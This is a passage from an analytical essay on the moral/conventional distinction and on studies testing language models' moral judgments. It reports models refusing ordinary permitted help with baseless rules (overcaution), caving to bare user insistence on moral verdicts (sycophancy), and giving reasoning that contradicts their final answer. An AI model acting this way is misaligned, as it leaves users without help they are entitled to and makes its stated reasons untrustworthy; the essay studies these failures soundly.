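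These students had made a moral judgment, according to the criterion judgments. Turiel and his co-authors acknowledged this but preferred to keep the word "moral" for clear cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. They can use the word that way, but if researchers can overrule the criterion judgments when the reasons are of the wrong kind, those judgments do not determine whether a judgment is moral.

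Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues have since combined Haidt's kind of story with Turiel's kind of question, in Mongolia (2016) and China (2020). They asked about eating a pet dog, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple, and they asked whether anyone was harmed. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they had called harmless. These are the best studies on the question because they avoid the main faults of earlier studies on both sides.

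A defender of the harm account could say that people sense a victim even when they deny there is one. Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that intuitively harmless wrongs do not exist, because people's perception of harm is very flexible. A Mongolian who says that nobody was hurt may still vaguely sense an injury to the temple or the nation. But if any condemnation can be traced to perceived harm, the theory is hard to test with interviews, and "harm" means much less than it does when a child is crying on the ground beside a swing.

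### One scale of badness

People's answers to the permission question might simply reflect how bad they think each act is, if they also think that a teacher can excuse small offences but not big ones. In most studies the moral items are also the more serious ones, so this would produce the usual results even if people didn't distinguish moral rules from conventions.

Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker's conference paper, which the philosopher David Shoemaker used against Blair, supports this explanation. When moral and conventional violations were equally serious, children no longer distinguished between them, even in the reasons they gave, and if anything thought the conventional rules more binding. The American adults who judged acts in "country A" showed something similar. They rated selling fake concert tickets worst and wearing pyjamas to work least bad. When the local norm allowed the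 acts, they still condemned selling fake tickets most often and wearing pyjamas least often.

However, Turiel reported that people sometimes consider a breach of convention worse than a minor moral wrong. For example, they thought it more serious for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser. The comparison could settle the matter if people who consider the dress more serious still say that a teacher can permit it but can't permit the theft. One would want to see that result for many pairs of acts, with seriousness measured each time. Until then, the conference paper is a reason for suspicion but little more.

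### A natural kind with exceptions

Despite these exceptions, the task might identify moral judgments. The philosopher Victor Kumar defended this view in 2015 by treating moral judgment as a natural kind, like gold or water. Chemists found out what gold is by studying clear samples rather than analysing the word. They looked for properties the samples shared, then used those properties to decide doubtful cases such as fool's gold. Psychologists could likewise start with clear moral judgments, such as that it is wrong to hit a child, and find out which features go together in them.

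Kumar lists four such features. When people judge an act morally wrong, they regard it as serious, as wrong in other places and times, as wrong whatever an authority says, and as objectively wrong, so that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. He leaves out Turiel's requirement that people give harm, justice or rights as their reason, so his account allows for students who condemn incest because it is unnatural. He also says that the features only tend to occur together, so a few cases like those of the commandos or drunken sailors would not refute his account either.

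Stich has three doubts. First, studies of whether ordinary people are objectivists about morality have given mixed results, which vary with the issue and with how researchers describe the person who disagrees. Second, when he wrote, nobody had measured all four features in the same people. Third, he doubts that seriousness belongs on the list, because he would bet that most people think it worse to turn up naked at one's grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser. Kumar can reply that moral wrongs are usually more serious than conventional ones, but Stich asks what "usually" could mean when nobody can count all the possible wrongs of each kind.

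His second doubt is weaker now, because *Folk Moral Objectivism* shows that people who consider an unjust harm objectively wrong also tend to think it wrong everywhere, which links two of Kumar's features. The third doubt seems right, though Kumar could drop seriousness and keep the other features. But he needs some limit on exceptions. The features still cluster if 14 percent of people accept hair-pulling when nobody forbids it, but if more than half accept the abuse of trainees, he has to explain why, and consent is probably the best explanation.

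Stich co-authored both the 2007 survey and the study of seven societies, and he admits that he is "hardly an impartial observer". He and Machery also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the distinction, where they are more cautious and call the success of the natural kind defence an open question. Machery argues elsewhere that wrongs seem to divide neatly into two kinds only because Turiel's school used a narrow set of acts. He, Stich and Joseph Henrich therefore began asking people directly which of their judgments they consider moral. Their questionnaire describes 20 judgments from different cultures, for instance that fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach. Participants say whether they agree and whether their own view is a moral judgment or some other kind. Stich cites a study by Levine and colleagues in which Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans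 differed strikingly over which judgments they called moral. If people's concepts differ that much, it is unclear whose concept the task should capture.

Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, adds that the support for the task is partly circular. Turiel took his criteria from philosophers and found that children's answers fitted them, and philosophers then cited those answers as evidence for their own views of morality. The support is not entirely circular, because the children could have answered differently, as Kohlberg's theory predicted. But the circularity helps explain why rationalists and sentimentalists both came to rely on the same experiments.

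### What a pass or a fail is worth

Someone who passes the task on the usual items might have relied on harm, on a belief in rights, or just on how bad each act seemed. A program that gave each act a single badness score and answered "still wrong" above some threshold would also pass, as long as the experimenters chose serious moral items and trivial conventional ones.

A fail is just as hard to interpret without knowing how other people answer the same question. A prisoner who says that a sergeant may abuse commandos if the Pentagon allows it agrees with 58 percent of the people in Kelly's survey. A language model that condemned the sergeant, the ship's officer of 300 years ago and the funeral ritual, whether or not the acts were permitted, would be stricter than most people in that survey. A scorer following Turiel's scheme might still give it full marks for the first two. Testers therefore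 need human answers to the same items.

If Stich is right that "moral judgment" names no natural kind, there may be no fact about whether a psychopath or a model makes moral judgments. Testers could still find out what changes a respondent's verdict, for example by keeping the beating and the permission the same and varying only whether the trainee had agreed to be beaten.

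## GPT-4 and later models on moral and conventional violations

Twelve years after the forced-choice study of offenders, Eyal Aharoni returned to its items. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) took ten violations from the research on offenders and asked GPT-4 to explain why each was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so as a measure of what models can do, the study is now mostly of historical interest. But it is still the most direct link between the prison research and language models.

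### Ten violations from the prison research

In a Turing test, people try to tell a computer's answers from a human's. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the answers concern right and wrong. They noticed that judges might identify the computer because its answers were better than a person's, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judges say which answers are morally better. Aharoni's team adapted both versions.

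Five of the violations were moral, including robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, shooting a dog and setting a fire. The other five were conventional, including wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, eating with one's fingers in a restaurant and, for a man, wearing a skirt to the office. The researchers asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters picked the best answer for each act. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same request with a length limit and kept its first answer, so the selection favored the students. GPT-4's answers were still longer, averaging 405 characters to the students' 324.

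American adults then compared the two answers about each act. Of 363 people who agreed to take part, 64 didn't finish and another 13 failed checks on attention or comprehension. The results come from the remaining 286, which is the number in the methods section. The abstract of the published version gives 299 because it includes the 13 who failed the checks.

The researchers didn't mention a computer at first, and only seven participants guessed that one was involved. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students'. They also agreed more with GPT-4's answers and thought that whoever wrote them was a better person. The two sets of answers didn't reliably differ in how compassionate, emotional or biased they seemed. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but not very large. Averaged over all these qualities, the typical participant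 favoured GPT-4's answer in 1.4 more of the ten pairs than the student's.

The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The typical participant was right about 70 percent of the time, and participants did better than chance on nine of the ten pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary test, though it had passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality, though participants most often mentioned word choice and length.

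All of these are ratings of short pieces of prose. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style. A later experiment, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), suggests that style is not the only cause. Participants read answers to moral dilemmas from humans and from two models older than GPT-4. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected whether participants thought a machine had written an answer, but these features were not themselves associated with whether they agreed with it. Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had actually written them. Whatever explains GPT-4's ratings, they don't show whether it would still condemn a robbery if someone in authority had allowed it.

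### Did GPT-4 draw the distinction?

Aharoni and colleagues write that GPT-4 "could make typical normative distinctions between moral and conventional transgressions", and add that criminal psychopaths can too. Their evidence about GPT-4 is ten explanations, one for each act. They don't report asking it about permission or about other places and times, and they didn't give it the forced-choice instructions. So although GPT-4 was given some of the same items as the prisoners, it has no score to compare with theirs.

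The explanations do bear on justification. GPT-4 wrote that the armed robber was threatening the victim's life and violating his right to safety. The student wrote that the robber had "hurt an innocent man". Turiel would count both as moral reasons. But this is a very easy case, because it would be hard to write three sentences about an armed robbery without mentioning the victim.

Wearing a T-shirt to a funeral is a better example, because a respondent could cite either the dress code or the mourners' feelings. An answer that cites the mourners' feelings would still be ambiguous, because the respondent may know that those feelings depend on the dress code. To find out, one would have to ask whether the T-shirt would still be wrong if the family had told everyone to wear one.

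The students' answers are also a poor guide to how people explain conventional violations. When the raters chose the best ones, they checked whether each answer gave at least one moral reason. That makes sense for the robbery, but for the man in the skirt it favours students who moralised. GPT-4's lead over the students was larger on the moral violations (a median of 0.9 pairs out of five) than on the conventional ones (0.4). Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been more impartial and nuanced about the moral acts. That's possible, but the difference is in how much people liked the answers, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4 separates the two kinds of rule.

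The paper also compares GPT-4 to psychopaths, who in an old phrase "know the words but not the music", because participants rated it highly for intelligence and rationality but not for emotion or compassion. However, the students, who were the best philosophy undergraduates in the sample, received almost the same compassion rating as GPT-4. That rating is therefore no more reason to compare GPT-4 to psychopaths than to compare the students to them.

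### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have put Turiel's permission and generalizability questions to a language model. Two surveys of the field list many moral tests that researchers have borrowed from psychology, but neither mentions the moral/conventional task. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists questionnaires about moral values, short stories about wrongdoing, and a test based on Kohlberg's stages. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds trolley problems, dilemmas about self-driving cars, and thousands of personal disputes from Reddit. The gap is surprising because the questions are short, the items are easy to find, and philosophers have given so much weight to the answers of children and prisoners.

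*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas and found that nearly all showed "post-conventional" reasoning. This doesn't fill the gap, because the term comes from Kohlberg, who used "conventional" for reasoning that appeals to law and social order, whatever the subject. In his sense, someone can reason conventionally about murder. That a model gives post-conventional reasons for stealing a drug doesn't show whether it knows that a teacher can permit pyjamas. The paper's more relevant finding for Turiel's "why" question is that some models gave a justification that didn't fit the action they had chosen. If that also happens on the moral/conventional task, a model's mention of the victim's pain would be weak evidence about what produced its verdict.

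MINT Lab describes another related test, a 2022 study by Jin and colleagues of whether models know when people may break a rule. The models of that time relied heavily on the literal rule and on associations with particular words, rather than on the rule's purpose. Turiel's question is similar, but it concerns an authority's permission to break a rule, which is different from a good reason to break it. A man speeding to hospital has a good reason even though no authority has lifted the speed limit.

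*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) comes closer to testing the role of authority, though in a different sense. The researchers told nine models that an expert or a majority favoured a particular answer, and recorded how often the models switched to it. On factual questions, GPT-4o switched 20.9 percent of the time when the suggested answer was right and 6.4 percent when it was wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 15.3 and 13.1 percent. The other models showed the same pattern on moral questions, and the paper concludes that the models lack a filter for resisting bad moral advice.

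That conclusion is too strong. Before any pressure, the models' moral answers agreed with the benchmark only about half the time, which is roughly chance. If a model's own view is unrelated to the benchmark's answer, it can't distinguish advice towards that answer from advice away from it, so we would expect it to follow both at equal rates. The study also tests a different kind of authority from the one Turiel's question requires. Its authority corrects the model's opinion, whereas Turiel's is a character in the story, whose permission is one of the facts the model has to judge. A model may defer to an expert who tells it that hitting is fine, and yet answer that hitting is still wrong in a story where a teacher allows it.

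### The old telephone and the judge

Researchers most often test models' moral judgments with one-sentence vignettes about somebody doing something wrong. Most come from a set of over a hundred that Scott Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a co-author of the forced-choice study, helped write them. The vignettes are based on moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and others, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. The set also includes breaches of social norms for comparison, so for many models it is the closest thing to a moral/conventional test that researchers have run.

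Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of these vignettes to 21 models. They included OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, four Claude models from Anthropic, four Gemini models from Google, three Llama models from Meta, two DeepSeek models and two versions of xAI's Grok. Each model rated how wrong the behaviour was from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). The models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI rated breaches of social norms about 0 on average, lower than Americans had. The Grok and Meta models rated them at least as severely as people did. Kirgis reports these results by company, not by model.

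Most of the models appear to separate moral from conventional violations almost perfectly, but one of the social-norm vignettes describes something nobody would scold a person for: using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Turiel's conventional violations are things people do consider wrong, so giving this vignette a wrongness score of 0 doesn't show that a model can tell a conventional violation from a moral one.

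The higher scores from Grok and Meta's models are equally hard to interpret. The models could be mildly over-classifying, treating an eccentric habit as a moral failing, or they could be avoiding the bottom of the scale. The survey didn't include the permission question, which would help to separate these possibilities.

Some of the vignettes presented as moral violations are better examples of conventional ones. In the authority category, a man turns his back and walks away while his boss questions his work, much like the child in Blair's stories who turned his back on the teacher. In another vignette, a woman refuses to stand when the judge enters. Turiel would presumably ask whether she could stay seated if the judge had said that nobody had to stand, and most people would surely say yes.

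Kirgis found that models rated violations of authority, loyalty and sanctity less severely than Americans did, and violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely. He describes this as a liberal slant. Another possible explanation, at least for authority, is that models treat as conventional some acts that the average American sees as moral violations. Both explanations could be true, and ratings of wrongness can't distinguish them. For nearly every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, so later models won't necessarily agree with people more.

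Severity ratings are also a poor guide to harm. Clifford's American raters gave 3.0 to a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it, and 2.9 to a man who whips his pony for escaping. A model that matched both ratings exactly would reproduce human opinion, but this wouldn't show that it distinguishes acts that have a victim from acts that don't.

### How stable are the ratings?

A model may rate the same vignette differently when asked again. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested this in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, a paper for a 2026 conference. They gave six models 90 of the vignettes five times each, in different orders. They left out the social norms but reported each model separately. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if a model rates every vignette identically each time and near 0 if its ratings differ no more between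 vignettes than between repetitions.

| Model | Average wrongness (0 to 4) | Repeatability, all vignettes | Care only | Authority only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.29 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 | 2.26 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Grok 3 | 2.26 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.69 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Mistral | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.10 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

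All six models were less consistent about authority than about care. If the authority vignettes are partly conventional, the models seem to be least consistent on the cases that matter most for over-classification. But this may be partly a statistical effect, because if a model rates all the authority violations about equally bad, even small changes between repetitions will produce a low consistency figure.

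Oliver and colleagues also asked for a one-sentence reason with each rating. They used a computer program to sort the reasons by moral foundation, and kept the program's first label whenever it matched the category the vignette was meant to represent. Because they used the expected answer to decide which labels to keep, their results can't provide an independent count of how often models mentioned harm when they should have.

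Other comparisons suggest that models exaggerate the differences people see. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and an older model predicted the average ratings 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the real ratings but were clearly wrong for 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight human experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models' answers varied less than people's, and effects found in humans were often larger in the models.

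If the same thing happens on Turiel's questions, a model could look like a better moral judge than the children. Preschoolers sometimes accepted hitting when a teacher allowed it, and some adults condemned wearing pyjamas even where everyone had agreed to allow it. A model that never did either would match the textbook account of the distinction more closely than people do. That might be because it understands harm better, or because it has learned the most common answer and gives it every time.

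### Moral content inside the models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the distinction inside models as well as in their answers. They examined 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a text. The researchers averaged these numbers over vignettes about one kind of moral violation, such as cruelty, and subtracted the average for vignettes about breaches of social norms, a comparison they based on Turiel's work. The result is a direction, and the further a new text's numbers lie along it, the more the model's internal state resembles its state for cruelty.

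Seven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text. In all seven, the directions separated moral content from the social-norm baseline for all five moral foundations. People who rate a chatbot's answers may reward it for condemning cruelty more than bad manners, but the base models had something like this distinction before anyone rated their answers. Later training strengthened the separation in some models and weakened it in others. In one Qwen model, it weakened the separation for all five foundations.

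The separation was weak in places. Yu and colleagues report only that, in every case, a randomly chosen moral text was further along the direction than a randomly chosen baseline text more than 55 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. They measured this at whichever layer gave the clearest result. The direction may also partly reflect how bad an act is, since cruelty is worse than odd manners.

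The researchers also argue that the five separate directions support Haidt's view of morality over the view that every moral judgment is about harm, but this doesn't follow. A model can represent betrayal and assault differently because they are different subjects, and someone who thinks both are wrong only because they hurt people would expect this difference.

### Can the models rank wrongs?

A model could pass the task on the usual items using only a single badness score for each act. If models behave as if they had such a score, their choices should be transitive. For example, a model that ranks betrayal as worse than rudeness, and cruelty as worse than betrayal, should rank cruelty as worse than rudeness.

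In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, queried between January and April 2026. They arranged 42 of Clifford's vignettes in six blocks, from most to least severe. Each block had one vignette for each of seven moral principles, which makes 21 possible pairs. The model had to say which act in a pair was morally worse by answering "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, then swapped the order of the two acts and asked again. Each model thus produced 12 sets of 21 probabilities.

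P(x, y) is the probability that the model picks x as worse than y. A set passed the easiest test if the seven acts could be ranked so that P(x, y) was at least 0.5 whenever x ranked above y. A stricter test required at least 0.9. A set passed the third test if its probabilities could come from a model that draws one of several rankings at random for each choice. A set can pass the easiest test and fail this one. For example, if a model always picks x over y and y over z, every ranking it draws from must put x above z, so it should always pick x over z. If it does so only half the time, random draws from a set of rankings can't explain its choices.

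36 of the 60 sets passed the easiest test, including 10 of GPT-5.2's 12 and 9 of DeepSeek's. The models differed more on the other measures.

| Model | One ranking, at least 0.9 on every pair (of 12 sets) | Mixture of rankings (of 12 sets) | Same result after swapping the order (of 6 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | 0 |
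| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of these models lack the structure that moral competence would require, but their figures allow a slightly more favorable reading. There are 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, about one in 400, form a consistent ranking. A model that answered at random would almost never pass the easiest test, so 36 passes out of 60 mean that the models' answers have some order.

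These rankings may have little to do with morality. When the researchers swapped the order of the two acts, the ranking or the pattern of failures changed in 26 of the 30 blocks. In the most extreme case, Grok's fourth block, one order put a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst offender and a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman second to last. In the other order, the two switched places. A preference for whichever act comes first could produce reversals like this, and could even produce a perfect ranking if the acts always appeared in the order of a fixed list. The researchers acknowledge that people's moral judgments also shift with the order of the questions, but it is hard to believe that many people's would shift this much.

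When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models now had a consistent ranking. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match any of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of averaging. They are right that an average can hide how erratic the individual answers are. But averaging over both orders is also the normal way to remove a preference for the first option, and what remains may be a real though weak tendency to treat physical harm as worse. It's less clear that the tendency concerns harm itself, because Clifford's raters had considered the physical harm more severe than the disloyalty in every block. A model that had only learned how bad people think each act is would give the same result.

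The models in this test are much newer than GPT-4, but all five answered without written reasoning because the method depends on the probability of the first word. The researchers couldn't include Claude because its developer doesn't release those probabilities. Models that work through a problem before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, and they might rank the acts more consistently. A study that put the permission question to models would have to test them both with and without reasoning. It would also have to vary the order and labels of the answers, since Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral verdicts can change when "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)". If a model answers that pyjamas are still wrong after the teacher has allowed them, it may be over-classifying, or it may have chosen "still wrong"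 only because that option came first.

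## Models that uphold rules they recognise as baseless

Researchers can also learn how a model treats rules by asking it to help someone break one. Turiel's permission question is whether a teacher can make hitting acceptable by allowing it. The reverse question is whether someone can make a harmless act wrong just by forbidding it. With conventions, they usually can if they have the right to make the rule, so a teacher can ban pyjamas at school but a passer-by can't.

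*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help users break rules that lack this kind of backing, or that the users had a good reason to break. The models usually refused, often after discussing the case against the rule.

### Red clothes and flooded footpaths

Pattison and his co-authors sorted their cases into five groups. In the first, whoever made the rule had no right to make it, like a city council trying to regulate trade between states. In the second, the rule was indefensible, like a workplace ban on red clothing that serves no purpose. In the third, the authority applied a reasonable rule unfairly, for instance by taxing income earned before the tax existed. In the fourth, the rule was fine but the user had a good reason to break it once, like a hiker who crosses private farmland because a flood has washed out the only path. The fifth group,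 the control, contained rules that were just and that nobody had a good reason to break.

The researchers paired these groups with 19 types of authority, from national governments and armies to landlords, families and sports clubs, and left out pairings that made no sense. A language model then wrote 1,290 short requests in which a user describes the situation and asks how to do the forbidden thing. Automated checks rejected cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the user's plan involved something like forgery, which a model might refuse for other reasons. Two human reviewers each approved 98 percent of a sample of 200.

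Eighteen model versions from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, answered the requests. GPT-5.4 then classified the replies without being shown which model had written them. A reply counted as a refusal if it left the user unable to do what they had asked about, even if it offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer.

In the four groups where the user had a good case, the models refused in 14,650 of 19,430 replies, or 75.4 percent. They helped in the other 24.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent when the rule was just. Some of this caution concerned dangerous information, as an automated check found that 57.4 percent of the cases called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm. In the remaining cases, the models still refused 59.6 percent of the time.

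The models discussed the case against the rule in 57.5 percent of their replies, but they were only slightly more likely to help when they did. The published percentages imply that they helped in about 26 percent of the replies that discussed it and about 23 percent of those that didn't.

The share of replies that accepted the user's case that a rule was baseless and still refused must be lower than 57.5 percent. That figure includes any reply that treated the rule's standing as an open question, even if it ended up defending the rule. Human reviewers also found that GPT-5.4 was too ready to classify replies this way. The study doesn't report the true share.

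The group of justified exceptions is also uneven. One of its subtypes covers plain violations of a good rule. The researchers' example is a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, which few people would call justified. The automated checks should have removed such cases, but some may remain. The models helped least in this group (22.7 percent), and some of those refusals may have been correct.

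### Strict models and strict prisoners

Blair's psychopaths treated a convention as a moral rule when they said that talking in class was still wrong after the teacher had allowed it. The models resemble them only partly, in treating weak rules as binding. The psychopaths judged whether an act was wrong, whereas the models declined to help, and someone can refuse to help with an act he considers harmless. The teacher in Blair's study had also lifted the rule, but in the blind refusal cases the authority still enforces it. A user who breaks it may be punished, so a model could advise against breaking it without thinking the act wrong.

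The causes probably differ too. Blair thought that his prisoners wanted to look reformed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a request for help with breaking a rule superficially resembles one. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which safer models also refused harmless requests more often, with a correlation of 0.89. In both cases leniency has worse consequences than strictness. But the prisoner has to want to make a good impression and guess what the interviewer would like to hear, while training can make a model refuse without any such aim.

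The models also distinguished between the rules, which the psychopaths hardly did on the permission question. They helped about six times as often when the user had a good case as when the rule was just. So they seem more like the invented man who rates every violation as wrong but the moral ones as worse.

The models varied widely in strictness. The GPT-5.4 versions helped with at most 10.8 percent of the requests where the user had a good case for getting around the rule. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of these, but also with 33.5 percent of the requests to get around just rules. Pattison and colleagues call Grok more permissive rather than more discriminating. That seems right, since it was less than twice as likely to help when the user had a good case as when the rule was just.

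Unlike Pattison and colleagues, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) compared models with people, using everyday policies, in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. They asked 303 people and 13 models, all now outdated, to make decisions such as whether to buy flour for a friend's birthday cake for $10.01 when the friend had set a limit of $10. The models almost always refused, while 92.3 percent of the people would buy it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason from consequences alone, it answered that spending the extra cent might upset the friend.

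The flour isn't dangerous, so caution about helping wrongdoers can't fully explain the models' strictness. People also considered how far a request exceeded the limit. Most approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, and 90.6 percent refused one 15 miles outside it, while the models mostly refused both.

This strictness was fairly easy to change. Training OpenAI models on 50 human decisions with explanations made their decisions more like people's, even in unrelated scenarios. Fifty examples seem too few to teach a model what rules are for, so it is more likely that the models could already tell a trivial breach from a serious one and that the training changed how they responded.

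### When a user insists

A model that is strict about rules may still defer to the user. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models 240 short first-person accounts and asked whether each act was morally wrong or acceptable. They then replayed the conversation with one added line from the user and asked for a final answer. They also ran a control without that line, so they could subtract the answer changes that would have happened anyway.

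In some replays the user asserted the opposite verdict, for example "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong." In others the user only objected, for example "I don't think your answer is right." The table shows how much more often verdicts changed than in the control, in percentage points.

| Model | User asserts the opposite verdict | User only objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
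| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How far a model yields to an assertion barely predicts how far it yields to an objection. Across ten models, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.01. Models didn't reliably yield more when the user expressed greater confidence. Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict most often when the user sounded hesitant and least often when the user claimed to be certain.

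Some models hardly yielded. Claude Opus 5's answers didn't measurably change when the user asserted the opposite verdict, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 2 of 24,000 replays. GPT-6 Astra reasoned before answering and most of the others didn't, which may explain part of the difference.

In one account, the narrator pours water on someone's open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 had called this acceptable in all 21 of its earlier answers. When the user said they were fairly confident it was wrong, Sonnet 5 agreed.

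Strictly speaking, a model that gives way like this hasn't denied authority independence, because the user isn't the authority in the story. Someone can believe that no captain can make whipping acceptable and still change their mind about whether a particular whipping was cruel.

But she would normally need a reason, and the user in this experiment gives none. The line about the wound adds nothing about the injured person, the water or the narrator's intention. If the verdict changes anyway, the model's view of the harm wasn't enough to keep it fixed. A model could give the authority-independent answer, that hitting is wrong whatever a teacher permits, and still drop the claim as soon as a user disagreed. Its own verdict would then depend on what someone else says.

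One defence of the models is that another person's opinion is weak evidence and deserves some weight in a close case. The results partly support this. Assertions of the opposite verdict had an effect about 40 points larger on accounts where a model's earlier answers were divided than on accounts where they all agreed. But in the three models that yielded most to assertions, about half of the total effect came from the unanimous cases, where the models gave up verdicts they had reached every time before.

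In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) also found that models' deference has limits. They had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then gave them an argument for a different answer. The models moved 30 to 50 percent of the way towards an answer one or two points from their own, but only 7 to 24 percent of the way towards one at least four points away. A user might therefore talk a model out of a verdict on a white lie more easily than out of one on torture, although the study tested responses to arguments, not to bare insistence.

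*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved stages from the training of 30 open models and found that most yielded before the last stage of training, which many people blame because its human raters may reward agreement. Later training raised or lowered how much a model yielded, and largely determined which accounts it yielded on. One account, which is hard to call a close case, describes someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. An opposing opinion raised from 12 to 94 percent the probability that a model called Hermes-3 would abandon the verdict the researchers had written for it.

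### Reasons that follow the verdict

A model's explanations can change along with its answers. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, the study in which experts or a majority favoured an answer, analyses 500 written chains of reasoning from models that had given in to misleading advice. In 82 percent of the moral cases, the reasoning incorporated the advice. One model, for instance, wrote that staying up late to help your boss is acceptable because people in professional settings commonly accept it. In another 16 percent, the reasoning supported the original verdict but the final answer contradicted it.

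*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) describes chains of reasoning that treat the user's opinion as authoritative on a moral question. This is much closer to a failure of authority independence than a change of answer alone would be, because the stated reason why an act is right is somebody's opinion. It is another reason to be wary of a model's answer to Turiel's "why" question.

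### Company policy

Someone who thinks that models understand rules can reply that a refusal reflects the developer's policy, not the model's view of the rule. A bank clerk may think a form is pointless and still refuse to help a customer avoid it, because the bank would sack him for helping. His refusal doesn't show that he thinks the form is morally required.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this reply. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports that models learn to represent moral content during their initial training on text, and that developers add refusal later. In the model he studied most closely, the decision to refuse depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgments drew on much more. In a Llama model, however, refusal and moral judgment were entangled, so the reply may be true of only some models.

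A model also has only the user's word for what the rule is like. Pattison and colleagues made sure the facts in each request showed what was wrong with the rule or why the user should be an exception, but people who want to break good rules also call them unfair. A clerk who refuses a request because he doubts the customer's story is neither following policy blindly nor treating the form as sacred.

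If training can make a model refuse to help with an act it would call harmless, training can also make it condemn a robbery without any grasp of what is wrong with robbery. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) shows a similar mismatch in verdicts. Models that judged a person to be in the wrong when asked independently often withheld that judgement when replying to that person. Anyone who dismisses the refusals as policy therefore cannot consistently take correct verdicts on vignettes at face value as evidence of moral understanding.

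To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask a model to judge someone else who broke a rule, and then to help the user break the same rule. They would also have to vary whether the developer's instructions allowed such help and whether a reliable source confirmed the user's story.

| If the model refuses because | Verdict on someone else who broke the rule | If the developer allows help | If a reliable source confirms the story |
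|---|---|---|---|
| It treats every rule as binding | Wrong | Refuses | Refuses |
| It follows the developer's policy | Not wrong | Helps | Refuses |
| It doubts the user | Not wrong | Refuses | Helps |

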